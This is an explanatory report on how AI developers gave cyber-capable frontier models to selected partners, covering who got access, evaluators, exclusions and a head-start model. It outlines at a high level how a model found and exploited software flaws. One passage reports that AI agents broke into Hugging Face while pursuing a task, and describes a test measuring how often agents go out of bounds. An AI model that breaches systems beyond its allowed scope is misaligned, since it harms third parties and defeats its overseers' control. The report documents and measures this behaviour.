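# Cybersecurity vendors and big technology firms as early testers of frontier AI

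## What early partners are and how their work differs from an evaluation

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model that Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced on 7 April 2026 but chose not to put on general sale. The model is unusually good at finding and attacking flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many of these partners had already been using the model for several weeks. One of them, the large security vendor Palo Alto Networks, said in a statement printed by IT Brief Australia that it had spent those weeks finding complex flaws that older models had missed.

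At first, the public knew about the model only from a leak. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the magazine Fortune revealed the model's existence in March, and that Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft blog post about it. According to Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, Anthropic's staff had been working with an early version since 24 February. By the time outsiders could read a proper description of the model, it had been in use for six weeks at Anthropic and for some weeks at other companies.

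An early partner is an organisation that gets access to a model before its general release, or when there is no general release. In a general release, any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model, while in a restricted release the developer approves each user. Since April, developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have repeatedly restricted the release of models that are strong in cyber work. One of the two main programmes is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of what it calls Daybreak. Much of what the public hears about these models comes from the partners and the developers who chose them. The value of that evidence depends on what partners do with a model, and most of the time they are not testing it.

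### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that somebody can use to break its security. An exploit is a working method, usually a program, for doing so. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When data arrives over a network with pieces missing, OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code that updates the list checked where an incoming range ended but not where it began. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and OpenBSD treated the number as both below one limit and above another. The system then deleted the only entry on the list, tried to attach a new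 entry to it, and crashed.

Finding the OpenBSD vulnerability took little human effort. The Anthropic team put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a paragraph of instructions asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read the code, guessed at a weakness and ran the program to test the guess. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

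The next step is triage, which means checking whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. The security firm VulnCheck lists questions that a project's maintainers are well placed to answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty component and whether someone has already found the flaw. In one case VulnCheck describes, only one of five findings from Mythos was a real security flaw. Three were false positives, and another was a bug that did not affect security.

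In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a confirmed flaw privately to the maintainer and withholds the details until a fix exists or a deadline passes. Anthropic's deadline is 90 days plus another 45. Meanwhile, it has published hash commitments, which are short digital fingerprints of reports it is not ready to release, so that outsiders can later check a report against its fingerprint.

A flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, went through most of this sequence in 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how OpenAI's staff used the model GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8 and found that it wrongly skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaw and reported it to Google, which fixed it. The flaw now has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a disclosed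 vulnerability.

A fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues showed how quickly a model can exploit known flaws. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit succeeded. Repair is slower, and when Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

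Defenders and attackers want the same help from such a model, at least until the last step. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to break into a system that runs it. Even writing exploits can help defenders. Someone reading the source code around a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD might have assumed that a standard protection would stop any attack. Only the working exploit showed that the protection was missing there.

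OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concludes that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. But they concede that attackers could come out ahead in the short run if developers release such models carelessly. Developers give defenders early access to try to reduce that short-term risk.

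### Four kinds of outsider

Partners are not the only people outside a developer who deal with a model, or its output, at an early stage.

Government institutes receive a model to examine it. The two most relevant here are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They want to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI gave both institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber for these purposes, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The institutes answer to their governments, but developers also use their results. Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos Preview took account of findings from outside groups, including government bodies. Those groups looked at loss of control, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction as well as cyber attacks. Some results are also public, such as those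 in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Contracted evaluators are private organisations that do similar work for a developer. They also get the model and test what it can do, but they report to the developer, and the public usually reads their results in the developer's system card. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, describes a case in which the evaluator and developer did not fully agree. OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Cyber beat the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an AI security lab named in the system card, found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps. It is somewhat reassuring that the less flattering finding became public, although a developer still decides what goes into its own system card.

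Security firms hired to check findings may never use the model. They receive its bug reports, decide whether each flaw is real and how severe it is, and report back to whoever hired them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, objected that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and could not tell how often the model had flagged sound code. Anthropic later partly answered this by reporting that six firms, with some help from its staff, had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as that severe. The 62.4% is lower than the earlier 89% might suggest, but the two figures measure different things, and neither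 shows what the model missed.

Early partners get to use the model, often for free at first. Glasswing's terms limit that use to cybersecurity. Partners look for vulnerabilities in their own products and in the open-source code they depend on, and they first tell their own engineers, or the maintainers who have to fix the code, what they find. Anthropic said in its announcement that partners would share information with one another "to the extent they’re able" and that it would report to the public within 90 days.

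### Testing a model and testing with a model

An evaluator keeps the task fixed and examines the model. UK AISI, for example, has a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, a result that TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats. The seven failures count as much as the three successes, and the institute can give the next model the same task and compare the results.

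A partner uses the model to look for flaws in software and doesn't test the model itself. Nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so a week without findings may mean that the code is good or that the model is weak, and the partner has no strong reason to find out which.

Partners do learn about the model as they work, and some of what they learn would be hard to get from a benchmark. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had needed less than a day for problems on which earlier models had been tried, on and off, for weeks without success. This is an expert's judgement of real work, but it is a single remark, it doesn't include a count of the tasks on which the model failed, and OpenAI chose to publish it in the announcement of its own product. The same announcement reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber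 did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model from which OpenAI built it, at finding and writing up vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. OpenAI found this by scoring both models on the same task, whereas a satisfied customer would have had little chance to notice it.

The distinction is not perfectly clean, because evaluations can use real software too. Carlini and colleagues did so partly because Mythos Preview had nearly saturated their benchmarks, and because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. They also repeated an older experiment that tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. This was an evaluation even though the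 code came from a real browser, because the team kept the task constant and knew roughly how often the older model had failed. A partner could run such a comparison, but its engineers would be spending time on a question whose answer mainly helps other people.

A partner's ordinary work also hardly tests the model's own conduct. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI drew on the incident for a new test, which Riley describes. The model receives a difficult assignment in an environment full of services that are easy to break into but out of bounds. Without any safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. A company that wants its code repaired has no reason to set up such a test. It would probably notice a model going out of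 bounds only if something broke or its own monitoring happened to catch it.

### In what sense this is "pre-deployment"

Pre-deployment testing normally means examining a model before general release. The term doesn't fit Mythos Preview well. A footnote in Anthropic's system card describes the model as not released, while the main text describes a decision to release it to a small number of partners. Both are right, depending on what "release" means. Earlier, before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether it might damage the company's internal systems, which it had never done before.

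Once their free credits ran out, the partners would become paying customers, charged $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the arrangement as a "gated research preview" and lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as ways to reach the model. A model that dozens of companies run on their own code is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic planned no general release for this model, so the partners were not testing it ahead of one.

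The distinction between early partners and evaluators matters because restricted release does not reliably follow independent testing. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security vendors on 14 April and mentioned the two government institutes' access on 16 April, so it is unclear who had the model first. Approved Glasswing partners received Mythos 5.1 in September. UK AISI had not been able to test it before launch, though comparable American organisations had, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TNW. Anthropic gave no public explanation. UK AISI was able to test an earlier model, Mythos 5, even though it went only to selected US organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Readers therefore need to check separately whether a model has partners and whether it has been independently evaluated.

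A model can be released to the public without giving everyone the abilities that approved users were testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September but did not make all of its cyber abilities equally accessible, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Timeline, February to November 2026

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in limited preview on 7 May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing's original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber and two Daybreak access tiers on 10 August. Mythos 5.1 reached approved partners on 1 September,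 and later that month Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into a wider verification programme. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers on 5 November (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

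## Which firms got access first

Most of the organisations that first received Claude Mythos Preview make software or equipment that many others use. Anthropic named twelve launch partners for Project Glasswing, including itself. The other eleven work at different layers of computing, and a partner's layer largely determines what it can fix and who benefits.

| Layer | Launch partners | What a firm there can fix | Who depends on it |
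|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft | The software that runs its data centres and keeps customers' data apart | Businesses and public bodies that rent computing from it |
| Chips | NVIDIA, Broadcom | Future chip designs, and the low-level software that controls existing chips | Makers and owners of the machines that contain the chips |
| Operating systems and devices | Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation | The basic software of phones, computers and servers | Nearly everyone who uses a computer; Linux alone runs most of the world's servers |
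| Networks | Cisco | The software in equipment that directs and filters traffic | Organisations whose data passes through that equipment |
| Security software | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Its own products, and the rules by which they recognise attacks | Companies and governments that use the products for protection |
| Banking | JPMorganChase | Its own systems, and flaws in the open-source code it uses | Its customers, and the banks with which it exchanges payments |

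Google and Microsoft appear twice because each runs a cloud service and makes an operating system. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that supports the developers of Linux and other open-source software, so it can help get a flaw fixed but doesn't ship a product as Apple does. Specialist security companies were a minority. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’* counts two standalone security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

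How a fix reaches users depends on the product. If AWS corrects a fault in its cloud software, its customers benefit without doing anything. Apple has to get its fix onto each phone. A chip maker usually can't alter a chip it has already sold, so it has to work around the flaw in software. A security vendor can fix its own product and also update it to detect attacks on other companies' software. CrowdStrike's product runs on its customers' laptops and servers (known in the industry as endpoints), and its chief executive, George Kurtz, argued in a post quoted by CRN that this is where businesses encounter new AI tools.

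JPMorganChase fits this pattern least. Its repairs mainly protect the bank and those who deal with it, unless it finds a flaw in code that others also use. Pat Opet, the bank's chief information security officer, was also more reserved than most, telling Anthropic in a statement for the launch that the bank would take "a rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how to proceed.

The last column of the table is hard to quantify. Anthropic says that fixing flaws in its first partners' code reduces risk for billions of end users, but gives no breakdown by company. The claim is plausible for a group that includes Apple, Google and Microsoft, but it is little help in estimating what any one of the other partners adds.

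### The partners Anthropic did not name

At launch, Anthropic gave access to the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not publish their names, and only some have since become known.

IBM, which has clients in more than 175 countries, announced on 19 May that it was a member. IBM (2026) said that it had already been finding and fixing flaws through the project, so it had probably joined earlier and may have been one of the original 40. It added two kinds of software that the launch partners hardly covered: software for the mainframes that process financial transactions around the world, and the products of Red Hat, IBM's open-source subsidiary. The same press release advertises IBM's own security products. Membership therefore has some marketing value, and a company with nothing to sell has less reason to announce it.

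Anthropic named a few more firms in a progress report on 22 May. It said Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies' websites, had used the model, and it credited Oracle with fixing flaws several times faster than before. It also mentioned "one of our Glasswing partner banks", which implies that JPMorganChase was not the only bank among the partners. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tested the model too, but the report mentions this under a heading that covers both partners and external testers, so it isn't clear which Mozilla was.

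The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June came from more than 15 countries. They improved coverage of industries that were poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations use. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not explain how it reached that figure.

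Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers. However, one unnamed source gave the Financial Times a list of countries. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, the list covers Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, eight countries in continental Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. By contrast, all the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, as Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes.

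The evidence is stronger for South Korea, where a science ministry official told The Korea Times (2026) that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, the state body that responds to cyber incidents, had joined and secured access. The newspaper also expected Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom to take part, based on industry sources and without official confirmation.

An invited organization can wait months for access, as ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic would let the agency join. The two sides then negotiated for months over what the access would include. During the talks, on 12 June, the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic switched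 the model off for everyone. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the European Commission confirmed about three months after the first reports that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Techzine also lists NATO among the members.

The usual figure of about 200 partners may overstate how many had access. Wingrove and Metz (2026) write in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access in early June. But Anthropic had said on 2 June that each new organisation would first have to meet its security requirements, and ENISA, for one, was still waiting. A Reuters report carried by Hiru News puts Glasswing's membership at about 100 well-known companies and institutions. Perhaps its source counted only the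 American members, or only those already using the model. The most cautious reading is that Anthropic had selected about 200 organisations by June, but fewer were using the model.

Anthropic, the organisation itself or a responsible official has confirmed only about fifteen of these 200 names: the eleven outside launch partners, IBM, Cloudflare, and the Korean and EU agencies. Oracle and Mozilla might bring the total to seventeen. This makes it harder to measure what access achieved. Mosk compares the flaws that firms disclosed before and after the launch, but can place only the twelve launch partners and IBM in the group with access. Some of the 40 unnamed organisations may well be among the "other" firms in the data, which would make the difference between firms with and without the model look smaller than it was.

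### OpenAI's list has more banks

On 16 April, nine days after Anthropic published its list, OpenAI named 17 organisations that had signed up to support Trusted Access for Cyber. Eight are in finance: Bank of America, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, US Bank and the asset manager BlackRock. Five are security specialists (CrowdStrike, iVerify, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler), and the other four are Cisco, Cloudflare, NVIDIA and Oracle. By comparison, only one of Anthropic's eleven outside launch partners was in finance.

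Five organisations were on both lists: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Cloudflare, which was using Mythos Preview by May, brings the overlap to at least six. Apple, AWS, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were only on Anthropic's list, so OpenAI's named supporters included no maker of a major phone or desktop operating system. The lists aren't perfectly comparable, because signing up to support a programme is a looser commitment than using a particular model, and OpenAI did not say which of its 17 supporters were already working with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

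Still, the difference in membership probably affects how much the public can learn. A company that fixes a flaw in software it sells normally has to tell customers to update, which leaves a public record, while a bank that fixes a flaw in its own payment system has no such reason to tell anyone. The groups also overlap, so if Cisco and CrowdStrike praise both developers' models, readers are hearing twice from the same few companies, though those companies are also unusually well placed to compare the models.

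OpenAI gave more visible support to small specialist firms. It committed $10 million in credits for its models, and the first four recipients were Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Socket and Semgrep work on the software supply chain, the outside components that programmers build into their own products. Calif and Trail of Bits combine AI models with human experts to look for vulnerabilities. Firms like these may do more for open-source software per dollar than a large vendor would, since looking for flaws in other people's code is a large part of their business. OpenAI's announcement mentions only the credits, which do not by themselves give a firm approval to use the most permissive model.

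By 7 May, OpenAI was grouping its partners by their role in defence: finding and patching flaws, keeping bad components out of new software, watching for attacks, or blocking attacks at the network while customers wait for a fix. The new partners included the chip maker Intel and the security companies SentinelOne, Snyk and Gen Digital. CyberScoop also lists Fortinet and Akamai. In June, OpenAI and Trail of Bits brought in open-source projects directly through an initiative called Patch the Planet. According to ITPro, more than 30 projects committed to take part, including the programming languages Python and Go and the data-transfer tool cURL.

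In June, OpenAI also limited its new general model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the US government's request. By August it was widening access again through the vendors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes placing the models inside products that security companies already sell. Eleven days later, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in its own code-scanning product and said that partners' tools would follow (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A hospital or town council can therefore benefit from a restricted model by buying from a partner, without being one itself.

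### Google as partner and developer

Google was a Glasswing launch partner, but it also builds frontier models and now runs a comparable programme of its own. That programme began in July with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model that Google's AI laboratory reserved for governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google did not publish its criteria for choosing them (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026).

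On 2 September, Google turned the pilot into the Fairwind Program, with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) says the program gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and technology platforms on which many others build. Few of Glasswing's named launch partners belonged to the first two groups. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, says the program has more than 650 participants.

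That would make Fairwind more than three times the size of Glasswing after its June expansion, but the numbers may not measure the same thing. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only "a set of" the partners get the specialised cyber models. The page doesn't give a number. The programme is open to many kinds of defender, but organisations apply through the team that handles their Google Cloud account. The page directs those that aren't yet customers to Google Cloud's instructions for getting started.

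### Who was left out

Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join Glasswing. As Mosk explains, this followed from Anthropic's general terms and was not a decision about Mythos. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in either country, and in September 2025, seven months before the launch, it extended the ban to companies majority-owned from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. The rule excluded Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky, and it means that none of the 40 unnamed organisations can be Chinese or Russian. Chinese firms had capable models from domestic developers, but independent evaluations placed those well behind Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. The exclusion also affects people in Europe and America who use Lenovo laptops, since they rely on a company without access.

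Independent bug hunters were another large group without access. They search other companies' software for flaws and report them, often for a payment called a bug bounty. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside individuals and teams credited for at least one vulnerability in 2024. After April they had only public models to use while competing against the in-house teams of vendors that had Mythos Preview. A few hundred companies are much easier to check and supervise than thousands of individuals. Lack of skill can't be the reason for leaving the bug hunters out, since some of them had found serious flaws in these same vendors' products for years.

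OpenAI was more open to individual users, at least in principle. In a post that CyberScoop quoted, the company said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Individuals who passed verification could join Trusted Access for Cyber and use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. But OpenAI, too, reserved the preview of its most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group, mainly defenders of critical infrastructure.

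Most maintainers of small open-source projects got other kinds of help. At launch, Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for partners and other participants and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but many probably first encountered Mythos Preview through a bug report it had helped to write. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security.

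The first group included few utilities, and the June expansion added only some of the others. Anthropic's yardstick, whether an attack could affect 100 million people, puts the rest at a disadvantage. An attack on a local water company could never affect that many, so the company would have to rely on its software suppliers being partners. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as it had selected by then.

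Independent researchers waited six months for a Mythos model, until Anthropic widened its verification programme in October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, they can now apply, as can open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, for the lowest of three tiers, Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.1. They can use it to analyse malware and to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Developing exploits requires the next tier up, which only organisations can apply for.

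## The reasons for giving large vendors a head start

Anthropic describes Project Glasswing as a "head start" for the defenders of important infrastructure. The programme draws on an older idea called differential access, which means shaping who can use a cyber-capable model, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers.

The argument for a head start has four premises. Other developers, including careless ones, will soon have models with similar abilities. Defenders can do useful work before then. A fix by a major vendor protects everyone who uses its products. Finally, large vendors are practical to vet and have the engineers to act on what a model finds.

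The case for giving large vendors a head start depends on four premises. If the model's abilities weren't going to spread, the developer could keep the model to itself. If defenders couldn't use the head start, they would get little more than a list of problems. If the partners' fixes didn't reach others, only the partners would benefit. And if large firms were no easier to vet than anyone else, there would be little reason to start with them.

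A developer can apply the idea more or less strictly. It can promote access to a model of modest ability by opening it to everyone and helping important defenders adopt it. It can manage access to a riskier model through tiers. For example, major software makers might get the model with few safeguards, while vetted researchers get a version that will write an exploit to prove a flaw but won't plan a campaign against a named target. For the most dangerous models, which could give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, the developer can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders. Glasswing began near this strict end, while OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber uses tiers.

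The developer can also run the model itself and share only the results. Anthropic has done this too, scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects and reporting flaws to the maintainers.

Criticality and maturity largely determine which organisations should go first. Criticality is how much depends on an organisation, and maturity is how well it protects itself and how readily it can adopt a new tool. Apple and Microsoft score high on both. A water company is critical but often lacks the staff, so it may be better to equip the firms that supply and protect it. Independent bug hunters, who are harder to supervise, are the most likely to lose access when a model becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's choices in April closely followed this pattern.

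Advocates of strict access acknowledge that if attackers steal the restricted model or build their own, defenders who never had it will be worse prepared than they would have been under a looser scheme.

### How soon others catch up

The two main developers both expect these abilities to spread. OpenAI predicted in February that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months.

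Open-weight models matter most here because their developers can't withdraw them once released. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AISI, the leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reaches a similar figure using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

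Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, then narrowed the distance to Mythos in two steps. Its Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It failed to run code of its own choosing through any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the strongest models succeeded with about 20. But it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and no model before Mythos Preview had completed it at all.

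Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and its weights came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new simulated networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, a downloadable model reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview within about seven months of the April announcement, which is close to what Anthropic had forecast.

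A closed rival arrived much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Schneier pointed out that GPT-5.5 was also on general sale, and that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well if its user gave it more help. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he went further and called it simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

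Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. This conflicts with Schneier's view less than it seems to, because he was writing about finding flaws, and most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview may have been only a little better at finding flaws but much better at exploiting them. If so, the defenders left out of Glasswing lost less than they feared, since public models could do much of the searching. The restriction would still have been worthwhile for keeping the model's exploit-writing ability away from attackers.

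### A small model of the race

Simple arithmetic shows what a lead is worth. What follows is an illustration and not a forecast. Count the days from the moment partners get the model. They find a flaw on day d, the maintainer takes f days to fix it, and users take another u days to install the fix. Attackers get a comparable model on day L. The flaw is closed in time if

d + f + u < L

Suppose the head start is 120 days, fixing a flaw takes 14 days, and installing the fix takes another 30. Only flaws found before day 76 would be closed in time. If partners found flaws at a steady rate over the 120 days, they would close about 63% of them in time. If fixing took 90 days instead, fixing and installing would take the entire 120 days, so even a flaw found on the first day would be closed too late.

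Only the 14-day figure comes from a report about Mythos. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs found by the model took two weeks to patch on average. The 90-day figure is the usual disclosure deadline, so it represents a maintainer who takes all the time allowed. L and u are assumptions, although 120 days is close to the bottom of UK AISI's range. As a rough check on u, the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations took 43 days on average to resolve a vulnerability fully, up from 32 a year earlier.

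| Case | L | f | u | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 120 | 14 | 30 | Found before day 76 |
| Maintainers use the full disclosure deadline | 120 | 90 | 30 | None |
| Users take as long as Verizon's average | 120 | 14 | 43 | Found before day 63 |
| Attackers can misuse a rival model after a month | 30 | 14 | 30 | None |
| Attackers wait seven months for an open-weight model | 210 | 14 | 30 | Found before day 166 |
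| Seven-month wait, slow fixes | 210 | 90 | 30 | Found before day 90 |

The length of the lead depends heavily on what counts as catching up. GPT-5.5 was available within a month, but with safeguards that an attacker would have had to get around. The lead was closer to seven months if those safeguards held, but otherwise it was less than a month, too short to close any security holes.

Two weeks is probably too optimistic for f. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source bugs that Anthropic estimated it had reported. An average taken at that point presumably covers only the bugs already fixed, so it leaves out the slow ones. Anthropic said that most reports were still within the 90-day window and that it was probably missing some patches issued without an advisory. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

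The model is crude. It understates the risk by assuming that attackers can do nothing before day L. They already have weaker AI models, and a published fix can lead them to the flaw while users are still installing it. But the model also overstates the risk by assuming that attackers can attack on day L, when they still have to find the flaw and write an exploit. And users who install a fix promptly are safe however slow the others are.

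In this model, saving a day on fixing flaws or installing the fixes is worth exactly as much as an extra day of head start. That may be the best argument for Anthropic's plan, announced in June, to gradually shift its help from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

### Does a supplier's fix protect its customers?

A major supplier can fix a security flaw for thousands of organisations with a single update. The SolarWinds attack showed how widely one supplier's updates can spread. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's network management software, which about 18,000 organisations had installed.

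But customers still have to install a vendor's fix before it protects them. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Giving Microsoft better tools for finding flaws wouldn't have helped those hospitals, because Microsoft had already fixed this one.

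Many attacks don't depend on a flaw in a supplier's code. The criminals who caused the 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line, got in through a remote-access account that had no second login check. Attackers hit Israeli water systems in 2020 through control panels that were exposed to the internet with weak passwords or none. In May, Anthropic advised organisations to tighten their default settings and require a second login check, because these measures help even when a patch comes late.

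Large firms seem able to act quickly on their own code. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic contrasted this with open source, where fixes usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process. The comparison is inexact because the Claude Security count doesn't separate serious flaws from minor ones. The result also counts partly against a head start, because those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. Firms with capable engineers could evidently make rapid progress without a restricted model.

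### Who should choose the defenders

OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally who may defend themselves applies directly to Glasswing. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI repeated the point in a later plan for cyber defence, which argued against confining such models to a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*.

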